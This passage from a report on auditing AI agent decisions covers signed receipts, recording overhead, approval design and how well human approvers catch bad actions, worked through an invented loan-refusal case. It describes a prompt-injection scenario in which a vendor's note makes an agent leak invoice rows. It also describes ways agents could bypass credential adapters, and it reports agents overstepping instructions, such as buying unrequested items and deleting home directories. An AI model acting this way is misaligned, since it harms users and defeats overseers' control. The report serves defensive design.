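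The log's search results may be incomplete too. The log's operator could return only ten of the 20 receipts that match a lender's search, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests having the log sign a statement that its results are complete, downloading the whole log, or publishing in several independent logs. Sello's first version does not guarantee completeness, and the existing public log it uses may not support searches by token hash.

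Sello gives the applicant little direct help. The applicant's lawyer cannot read the receipts unless the lender decrypts them, and the lender's private key would also open all its other receipts. Figuera proposes that a future version could also encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key, so the regulator could read it without the lender's cooperation.

The most serious obstacle is that no services use Sello. Figuera acknowledges that they have no reason to in 2026, since neither customers nor regulators demand it. He suggests this could change if the law required receipts, if payment were tied to them, or if services that issue them could charge more. A large lender might have more success requiring receipts in its contract with the bureau, which already has to process every query. Small lenders would have less bargaining power.

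By Figuera's own description, Signet, a project for MCP, lets the tool's server sign its responses with its own key. He is therefore too strict when he finds that none of the seven systems he compares with Sello, including Signet, has service-side signing. Signet lacks a public log and separate encryption to the owner, but a lender that only wanted the bureau's signature might not need either.

### The cost of recording

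Aegis is software that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Nian and colleagues measured the delay Aegis added over 1,000 calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The median delay would add about 2% to a 0.4-second bureau query.

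False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for the lender than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If a loan decision took 20 calls and false alarms occurred independently at that rate, about one decision in five would have at least one false alarm. The delays would add only about a sixth of a second per decision.

The cryptography is a small part of the overhead. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call. Figuera's receipts take a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify. These figures exclude the time to send the receipt to a public log, which the service can do after answering the agent.

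Writing a log entry to a database can take much longer than writing it in memory. In *Persona-Execution Separation*, writing a hash-chained entry took 0.04 to 0.06 milliseconds in memory, but a median of 6.34 milliseconds in the product, which used a database. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 20 writes, but it suggests that lenders should test a recorder with the database they intend to use.

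Checks that use another language model are slower still. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that they take 150 to 500 milliseconds, compared with about 0.2 for signing and hashing. Its system saves time by writing log entries in the background while the agent continues, but a crash could destroy entries still in memory. For a payment or a refusal letter, the lender should store the entry before the action happens, even if that takes a few milliseconds longer.

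## Tying a human approval to the action it approves

Some tool calls should wait until a person approves them. The loan agent can read a payslip and query the credit bureau by itself, but the lender wants an officer to approve any refusal. The record has to show exactly what the officer approved, and the software has to carry out that action and no other.

### Where approval points belong

An *approval point* is a step at which the system must stop until an authorised person decides whether it may continue. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies recommend requiring approval before actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse, such as deleting critical records. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person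 approves it. This is sensible because an agent that could delete logs freely could erase the evidence of its other actions.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, adds payments, outgoing messages and final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare and law. It also covers unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. X0PA, a recruitment firm described in the framework, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people because those steps decide who gets a job.

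By these criteria, the loan agent can read the payslip and query the bureau without approval, but it needs approval before it marks the application as refused and sends the letter. The lender could reopen the application later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, work under a similar rule. They can read logs freely and change files inside the user's own project, but the user must confirm every computation the agents submit.

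If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA recommends denying it by default. For the lender, this means leaving the application pending rather than refusing it. A long wait can also harm the applicant, so the lender should set a deadline and name a substitute officer.

### One call, a whole plan or a class of actions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15 request human approval while the agent is running. Most of the 15 request it for one command or tool call at a time.

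Approving calls one at a time produces the most exact record. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment when a call needs approval. The system later resumes from that saved copy, so the parameters can't change while the approver is deciding. *Agenra* (2026) describes a permit that covers one exact operation and its arguments and expires after one use, even if the tool fails.

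The main drawback is the number of approval requests. According to Wang and colleagues, asking a coding agent to reorganise one part of a program can trigger dozens of them. A series of acceptable calls can also add up to a forbidden result, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, and an approver who sees only the latest call cannot notice this.

A person who approves a whole plan can see how its steps fit together. In *Osprey* (2025), a system for controlling particle accelerators, the agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject each step. This approach suits accelerator control better than loan decisions. If Weber approved the plan "query the bureau, compute the ratio, refuse if it is above 43%" before the bureau replied, the approval would cover the method but not the refusal of this applicant.

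An organisation can also approve a class of actions in advance. IMDA describes how the data company Terminal 3 does this for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director gives the payroll agent a signed mandate that specifies which employee records it may use, the rules for expenses and the largest total it may transfer. Software running in protected hardware checks every action against the mandate, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt.

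Many products offer a looser version of this, an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues found that it is the most common way to reduce prompts and has the worst long-term security, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. In Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. An investigator might then find hundreds of commands that were all authorized by one click months earlier.

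A limit on a class of actions also needs a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the task to two other agents, allowing each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve its share of a common total before acting.

| The approval covers | What the record can show | What remains unknown |
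|---|---|---|
| One call | The exact action and arguments that the person accepted | Whether the person knew how the call fitted with the others |
| A whole plan | The steps, their order and any edits | Whether the person would have accepted figures that arrived later |
| A class of actions | The limits, who set them and for how long | Whether anyone considered a particular action |

For a decision about someone's rights, the lender should get approval for each individual action after all the evidence has arrived. One approval can cover both the change of status and the letter, since they carry out the same decision.

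### Why "Alice approved" is weak evidence

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, a separate paper from *Agent Flight Recorder*, discuss a log entry that reads "Alice approved". It leaves out four things that an investigator would need:

- the *artifact*, meaning the exact thing Alice approved, such as one version of a refusal letter
- the evidence she saw
- the version of the policy that applied
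- the path, meaning the steps the system took before it acted

The same is true of "approved by loan officer, 10:14". If the lender later produced a refusal letter, that entry would not show whether Weber had approved that letter or an earlier draft.

Such an entry also does not control what happens next. Before companies used agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually held the credential to make it, so approval and action went together. Now an agent may hold that credential while a person reviews the change on another screen. The agent could make the change without waiting for the review, and an investigator would find out only by noticing that the log had no approval.

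*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten runtimes for building agents and found that none produced a signed approval record that an outsider could verify.

### The contents of an approval entry

A useful entry identifies the approver and the action precisely enough for software to compare the approved action with the one about to happen. For the invented refusal, it might contain:

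| Part of the entry | Entry for application 4471 |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | M. Weber, loan officer with authority over personal loans, and how the system verified the login |
| Screen as shown | Hashes of the payslip, the bureau's reply and the letter on the screen, and the version of the software that displayed them |
| Exact action | Hash of the instruction to mark application 4471 as refused and send this letter |
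| Decision | Approve (the other options were edit and reject), with Weber's reason |
| Policies in force | Approval policy version 3, lending policy version 7 |
| Time | Request at 10:12 and answer at 10:14 on 14 September 2026 |
| Expiry | 18:00 the same day, or after one use |

The approval policy, also invented, states who may approve which actions and what evidence they must see.

Bindschaedler and colleagues want the review screen to show only documents that the system has logged, so that an investigator can later rebuild what the approver saw. The investigator still could not recover anything Weber learned elsewhere, for example in a phone call with the applicant. A written reason could record some of that information, and IMDA suggests requiring one for high-risk actions.

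The hash of the action should cover every detail that matters. European payment rules already apply this principle when customers approve online payments. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the approval code must be tied to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes. Brömme's list of audit questions includes whether the executed call used the parameters that the person approved.

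An approval can also go out of date while the action stays the same. The design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the current state of the task, as well as to the approver, the plan, the policy, an expiry time and a single transaction. If a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment.

All of this evidence could still come only from the lender's own record of a click. A grant from a separate authorisation server would be stronger evidence that Weber gave permission.

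### The guarded-commit design

In the guarded-commit design, a separate component called an *adapter* holds the credential for an irreversible action and uses it only after checking the approval. For the loan refusal, the adapter would hold the password needed to change the application's status and send the letter. The loan agent could send requests to the adapter but could not access the loan system directly.

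The process has six steps:

1. A *transaction manager* opens a transaction for the refusal. It notes the current version of the approval policy and the current end of the *ledger*, an append-only log of decisions.
2. The transaction manager fixes a plan of the possible steps. A *validator* checks that every route to the refusal passes through a suitable approval point, or *barrier*.
3. The agent works through the plan, and the runtime records the path it takes. The model's own account of the path does not count.
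4. Weber sees the evidence that the approval policy requires, then approves, edits or rejects the action.
5. The system adds the decision to the ledger, with hashes of the evidence and the action.
6. The adapter checks that entry and acts only if four conditions hold.

The first condition, *barrier coverage*, requires the system to have followed a valid path that contains the right kind of approval. Suppose the lender lets any loan officer refuse an application but requires a credit manager to approve loans above 50,000. Weber's decision would be enough for the refusal, but the adapter would not release a loan of 60,000 based on it.

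The adapter also checks that Weber decided under the policy version and ledger state that the transaction manager recorded at the start. An auditor can then judge the approval by the rules that applied to it. But a stricter policy adopted at 10:13 would apparently not affect a transaction opened at 10:10, so a lender that wanted to halt all refusals immediately would need another way to stop the adapter.

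*Artifact identity* requires the action's hash to match the one in the approval entry. The last condition, *safe reuse or automation*, applies only if no person made a fresh decision on the case.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. The system then checks the plan again or asks for a new decision.

None of this works if the agent can get the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's own credentials when they run commands, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They suggest giving the adapter a short-lived token that works for only one transaction, one step and one artifact. An operator could also block the agent's network access to the protected system.

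A narrow token matters because a credential can omit limits that were in the approval. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail server would then accept a message to anyone, even though every component had followed its own rules. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this much as the adapter does. A custodian holds the secret and uses it only for the operation the user authorised.

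### Edits, and changes after approval

Suppose the agent's draft letter gives the reason as "insufficient income". Weber replaces it with "debts of 1,450 against an income of 3,200, from a payslip dated 31 January" and approves the result. The ledger entry then contains three hashes:

H_pre = H(the agent's draft)

H_Δ = H(Weber's change)

H_post = H(the final letter)

Before adding the entry, the system applies the change to the draft and confirms that the result is the final letter. The adapter will send only a letter whose hash is H_post. If the lender keeps the three texts, an auditor can separate the agent's words from Weber's. If only H_post were recorded, the lender could claim that Weber wrote a reason that came from the agent.

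Suppose Weber approves the letter at 10:14, and the agent then queries the bureau again. The bureau reports debts of 1,540 this time, and the agent rewrites the letter with the new figure. The hash no longer matches, so the adapter blocks the refusal and Weber has to look at it again, even though the higher figure strengthens the case for refusal.

A new payslip would be harder to handle. If the applicant uploaded one showing 3,600 just after 10:14, the letter would stay the same and all four conditions would still hold, so the adapter would carry out a refusal that the lender's own files now contradicted. The design in *Beyond Approved Actions* could prevent this, provided the lender counted the applicant's documents as part of the task's state.

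The connection to the loan system might also fail after the adapter sends its instruction. The adapter then retries with an identifier derived from the ledger entry's hash. If the loan system supports this check, it can recognise the repeat and not send a second letter. Even then, according to Zhou and Zhang, an agent may react to a timeout by rewording or splitting its request, and the new request won't carry the old identifier. Withdrawing the approval at that point would block a retry but not cancel an instruction that had already arrived.

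### Reusing an earlier approval

Approvers have less to read if the system can apply an earlier decision to an identical case. The guarded-commit design allows this only when the approval policy is the same, the two cases match under fixed rules, and the original approver's authority is still valid.

The system then writes a new ledger entry instead of pointing the action to the old one. The new entry contains hashes of the current evidence and action, the location of the earlier decision, the version of the matching rules and the result of the authority check. It must refer to an original decision rather than another reuse, so an auditor never has to follow a chain of reuses.

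If the applicant submitted the same documents again at 15:00, the ledger would show that Weber decided once, at 10:14, and that software reapplied the decision. If the log instead repeated "Weber approved", a reader could think Weber had reviewed the documents twice.

The matching rules have to include everything that could affect the decision. If they compared only income and debts, a current payslip showing 3,200 would match the one from January, and the system would treat a sound refusal and an unsound one as the same case. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require exact matches and send all other cases to a person.

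A policy can also let some actions go ahead without a human decision. Such a rule must state which cases it covers, which checks software runs first, which errors those checks cannot detect, and how to reverse the action. One of the paper's examples lets changes to a program's documentation through automatically, but not changes to its login code.

### Tests of the design

To test the validator, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 artificial plans and planted three kinds of fault: a missing barrier, a barrier of the wrong type, and a barrier that covered only some of the paths. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on these faults, which the researchers chose themselves, but little evidence of how it would perform on plans written by real developers, especially plans with loops, which someone must first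 unroll into a fixed sequence of steps.

They also converted 271,035 public traces of human review into their record format. Most came from Wikipedia's translation tool, where people correct machine translations before publishing them. Of the traces, 252,386 included a stored artifact, and replaying each of these reproduced the recorded hash. This shows the format preserves content correctly, but any competent storage system should pass the same test.

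The traces were more informative about reuse. The researchers went through the past decisions in sequence and calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped. The translation traces had no dates, so they used the order of the entries in the published data. They then compared each skipped case with what the human reviewer had decided.

| Type of review | Traces | Skipped through reuse alone | Skipped through reuse and automation rules | Skipped cases, with rules, that differed from the human decision |
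|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule in use) | About 38% |

Reusing earlier approvals saved almost no work on code because exact matches were rare. It saved much more on writing suggestions, but the software matched cases only by the preceding text and the type of request, and people often made different choices in cases it treated as identical. Neither choice was necessarily wrong, but the earlier approval was a poor guide to what the person wanted the second time.

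The translation results also include a rule that skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk passages if they passed automatic checks. In about 63% of the extra reviews it avoided, the rule's outcome differed from the human decision. In some of these cases, the reviewers had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the checks could not assess. Because each ledger entry named the rule behind it, the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule. A lender could use the same information to find every refusal that a faulty rule had let through.

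None of the public traces recorded whether the reviewers had authority to decide. The researchers therefore invented test cases with valid, missing, expired and mismatched credentials, and confirmed that the software rejected the bad ones. The reuse figures measure how often similar cases came up, not how often a full system could safely have reused an approval.

Nobody has yet tested the design in a live deployment. The experiments did not measure whether an agent could get around the adapter, whether the review screen displayed the evidence faithfully, or how much the extra checks would slow people down. The design also covers only one approver per barrier, so a lender that requires two signatures for large loans would have to extend it.

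The researchers did not run a comparison with existing tools either, although they reviewed the features of several. GitHub, the code-hosting service, can tie an approval to a specific version of a code change, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or to the policy version. Permission prompts in coding agents stop a command until someone answers, but leave no record that a later check could use. None of the tools met all four conditions without extra work. The researchers accept that their design would add little to a system that already kept equivalent records.

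In the invented refusal, all four conditions would hold. Weber had the authority, the letter was the one on the screen, and the system followed a valid path. The design can establish that a valid approval covered the action, but not that Weber noticed the date on the payslip or made the right decision. The lender could make the error less likely by adding to the plan an automatic check that rejects payslips more than three months old.

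The paper also assumes the transaction manager, validator, ledger and adapter all work as specified. For a loan, the lender would probably run all four, so it could still forge Weber's approval unless Weber signed each decision with a key that the lender's software could not use.

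## How well human approvers catch bad actions

Suppose Weber signed the approval with a private key, and the adapter sent exactly the letter Weber saw on screen. The applicant's lawyer would know that a real person approved the refusal, but not whether that person was likely to notice a mistake. Researchers have begun to measure how well people catch mistakes by mixing bad requests with good ones and counting how many of each people approve.

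Approvers become less reliable when they accept a machine's output without checking it enough (*automation bias*) or answer so many prompts that they stop reading them (*approval fatigue*). In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into automation, including partly automated cars. They conclude that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow, disengaged and quick to approve. An agent that is nearly always right may therefore get the weakest supervision.

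### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

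The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each of these screens:

- a plain prompt with a short description of the action
- a detailed prompt that added the exact arguments of the tool call
- a log that added the user's original instructions and all the earlier steps in time order
- a *consequence ledger*, which contained the same facts as the log but joined the relevant steps into one statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting entries

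Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
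| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

These figures give a rough idea of how much an approval is worth as evidence. Volunteers were only 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one with the plain prompt, and about 3.6 times as likely with the ledger. This difference is a strong reason to keep a copy of the screen the approver saw with each approval.

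Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, and reorganising the same facts into a ledger cut them by another 8.3. The ledger's additional effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

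The ledger gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a loan officer would expect to see. Suppose instead that ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the study. Replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also reject about 58 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action does and how easily someone can correct a wrong rejection. People might also catch a smaller share of unsafe requests if they rarely saw one.

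The volunteers could rely on the ledger's statements because the researchers had made sure they were correct. In practice, monitoring software would have to produce those statements by tracking where each file came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. The researchers have not tested whether approvers would notice a false or incomplete statement. A confident summary could also cause automation bias.

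The monitor also helped when it could block actions without a human. Runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 of 120 to six, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Software can handle violations of clear rules and leave the approver more time for cases that need judgement.

### Permission rules set in advance

Asking people less often can also reduce fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the user's requests and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

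Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, used by 44 people, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. In the third, 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

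| Design | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a person was asked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Review by a model first | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-first design, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

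Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules usually left the decision to a person. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133 at the time, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

It isn't clear why people with rules approved so much more. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That cannot explain the whole result, because the group with rules blocked less overreach even when Yan counted everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the system had already screened the requests, but Yan did not test this.

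Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. In the case-by-case group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the case-by-case group approved about 32% of the overreach prompts and the group with rules approved about 61%, so the gap between them remains.

Another weakness is that Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, and these later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones.

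Participants in all three groups reported high control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. An officer's sincere statement that "I was in control of the decision" is therefore poor evidence that the officer would have caught an error. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing them.

### Approvals in everyday use

Coding agents provide the largest body of real approval data because they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

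A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, does not get tired of prompts, yet it approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission in a sample of the company's internal work. Judging whether approvers are paying attention requires knowing how many of the requests were bad.

Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

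The company published these results to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with the automated check as the default for many customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage than real users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click than the others from the start. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for a command that was meant to look dangerous.

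The rate in Anthropic's test is also much lower than the rates in the other two experiments. Volunteers who saw the plain prompt in the ledger study refused 45% of unsafe requests, and Yan's case-by-case group refused about 60% of overreaching requests. The tasks and participants differed, but so did the frequency of bad requests. They made up half of the requests in the ledger study and seven of 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command in a whole session. A loan officer who sees one bad recommendation in a hundred is in a similar position to Anthropic's testers.

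Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The automated check makes mistakes too. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

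*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a deleted home directory. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

The way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the setup.py file, so even an attentive approver could miss the danger without opening the file.

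These reports show two reasons for bad approvals, and an investigator needs to distinguish them. The organisation should change the screen if the prompt was uninformative, but a better screen may not be enough if the approver ignored a clear warning. The reports cannot show how often approval works, because people seldom write to a public forum about an accident they prevented.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they checked an agent depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect only fatigue and shouldn't be treated as a lasting preference, which is another reason to distrust the "always allow" button.

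### Mass sign-off at a health insurer

Professionals can also approve decisions in bulk if their employer organises the work that way. The best-known example is PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a process used by Cigna, a large US health insurer. It checks whether Cigna's policies cover the treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. Cigna can automatically pay claims that pass this check, while the others go to a company doctor, who can sign off a denial.

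Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the company's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told them. Patients then sued. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, their complaint cites the article's average of 1.2 seconds per claim and alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires.

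Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and the article misleading in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic claim information. It added that denial letters gave specific reasons and explained how to appeal.

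In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials* (Becker's) reports that the company has also said the technology is more than ten years old and involves no AI. According to Cigna, the review takes place after treatment, and a denial does not increase costs for patients who see in-network doctors. If Cigna is right about the technology, this is not an AI case, but the same question about the doctors' approval would arise if a language model had prepared the denials.

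In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed what Cigna calls the plaintiffs' primary claim, along with all the claims of three patients. He let other plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

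The court has not yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request for a class action, under a timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and UnitedHealth and Humana face lawsuits over a different tool, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

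Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents so far. A record of when each doctor opened each claim, what the screen displayed, and whether the doctor signed claims singly or in batches would do much to settle the dispute about how long doctors spent on claims. It would not settle whether the doctor needed to read the patient's file. Cigna argues that the codes and the policy can be enough, while the plaintiffs say that each patient was entitled to an individual medical judgement.

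### Signs of real review

Hsu and colleagues propose that financial firms rate an agent by how its approvers behave as well as by how the firm has configured the software. For example, a loan agent might pause for approval before each change to the lender's systems. If the log shows that officers approve almost everything by reflex, the firm would have to classify the agent as one that works alone and only occasionally asks for help. The signs they suggest a firm could look for include approval times, edits, rejections and responses to planted errors.

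Time is the easiest of these to record, but a log often shows how long the approver took to answer, not how long they spent reviewing. Weber received the request at 10:12 and answered at 10:14, but could have spent most of those two minutes on the phone. Averages can also mislead. A doctor might study one claim for ten minutes, decide that the same reasoning applies to a hundred others, and sign them all at once. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a payslip, a bureau report and a letter in one second.

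Longer reviews are not always better. In the ledger study, people took longer with the log than with the ledger but approved more unsafe requests. They probably spent some of the extra time working out how the steps fitted together. A lender should therefore compare times only between similar cases on the same screen. If it set a minimum review time of 60 seconds, officers in a hurry could leave the page open and do something else.

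Managers can also use the same measurements to make reviews worse. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a former company doctor, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and told her to work faster. She had been finding mistakes in the files, such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. An auditor who asks for approval times should also ask what targets the approvers had to meet.

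The lender could also log which documents an officer opens. If Weber never opened the payslip, and the approval screen didn't show its date, Weber could not have noticed that it was out of date. But opening a document does not prove that someone read it, and officers who know their clicks are logged can open every file. A good screen might also show the payslip's date beside the income, so a careful officer would have no reason to open the file.

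The lender also can't find out how carefully officers work just by asking them. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which the way developers reviewed code labelled as AI-written did not match how they said they would review it. A box that reads "I have reviewed all the evidence" records that the officer accepts responsibility, but it is weak evidence that the officer did the review.

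Edits and rejections show that an approver is willing to disagree, but how many to expect depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 10% of recommendations are bad, an officer who rejects only 1% may be careless, though the same rate could reflect careful work if only 1% are bad. Comparing officers who handle similar cases is more useful than setting one target for everyone. If four officers reject between 5% and 8% of recommendations and a fifth rejects none out of 500, the lender should review the fifth officer's work.

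Officers could easily meet a target for rejections by rejecting a few sound recommendations. They could meet a target for edits by changing "Dear applicant" to "Dear customer" in each letter. The hashes of the draft, the change and the final letter would all be valid, so someone would have to read the edits to see whether any mattered.

Pressure can also keep staff from disagreeing with a tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose tool predicts how long patients need rehabilitation. The company set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Under a rule like that, frequent agreement with the tool is weak evidence that staff thought it was right.

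Planted errors are the most direct test because the lender knows the correct answer. It could insert an invented application with an eight-month-old payslip and see whether the officer sends it back. Hsu and colleagues recommend repeating such tests periodically and intercepting the planted actions before they take effect. The audit trail should label each one as a test, in a field the officer cannot see, so that nobody later mistakes a test decision for a real one.

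The lender also has to count how many sound recommendations each officer rejects, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but be useless as an approver. The ledger study accounted for both kinds of error by reporting approvals of unsafe and legitimate requests.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If Weber catches eight planted errors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Few lenders would want to give each officer 100 false applications. They could combine the results for a whole team, but a good average might hide one officer who approves everything.

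Officers may learn to recognise the tests, for instance because the invented applicants have similar names, and warn their colleagues. Knowing that tests exist may also make officers more careful, which is good for applicants but means the results no longer describe an office without tests. The lender can raise the catch rate by planting only obvious errors, such as a payslip in someone else's name, so an auditor should ask to see the planted files as well as the score.

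## Re-running a decision and proving which model made it

An attorney for the applicant who suspects that the officer missed a mistake may ask the lender to run the decision again. Vendors use "replay" to mean several procedures, which can support very different conclusions.

### Three kinds of replay

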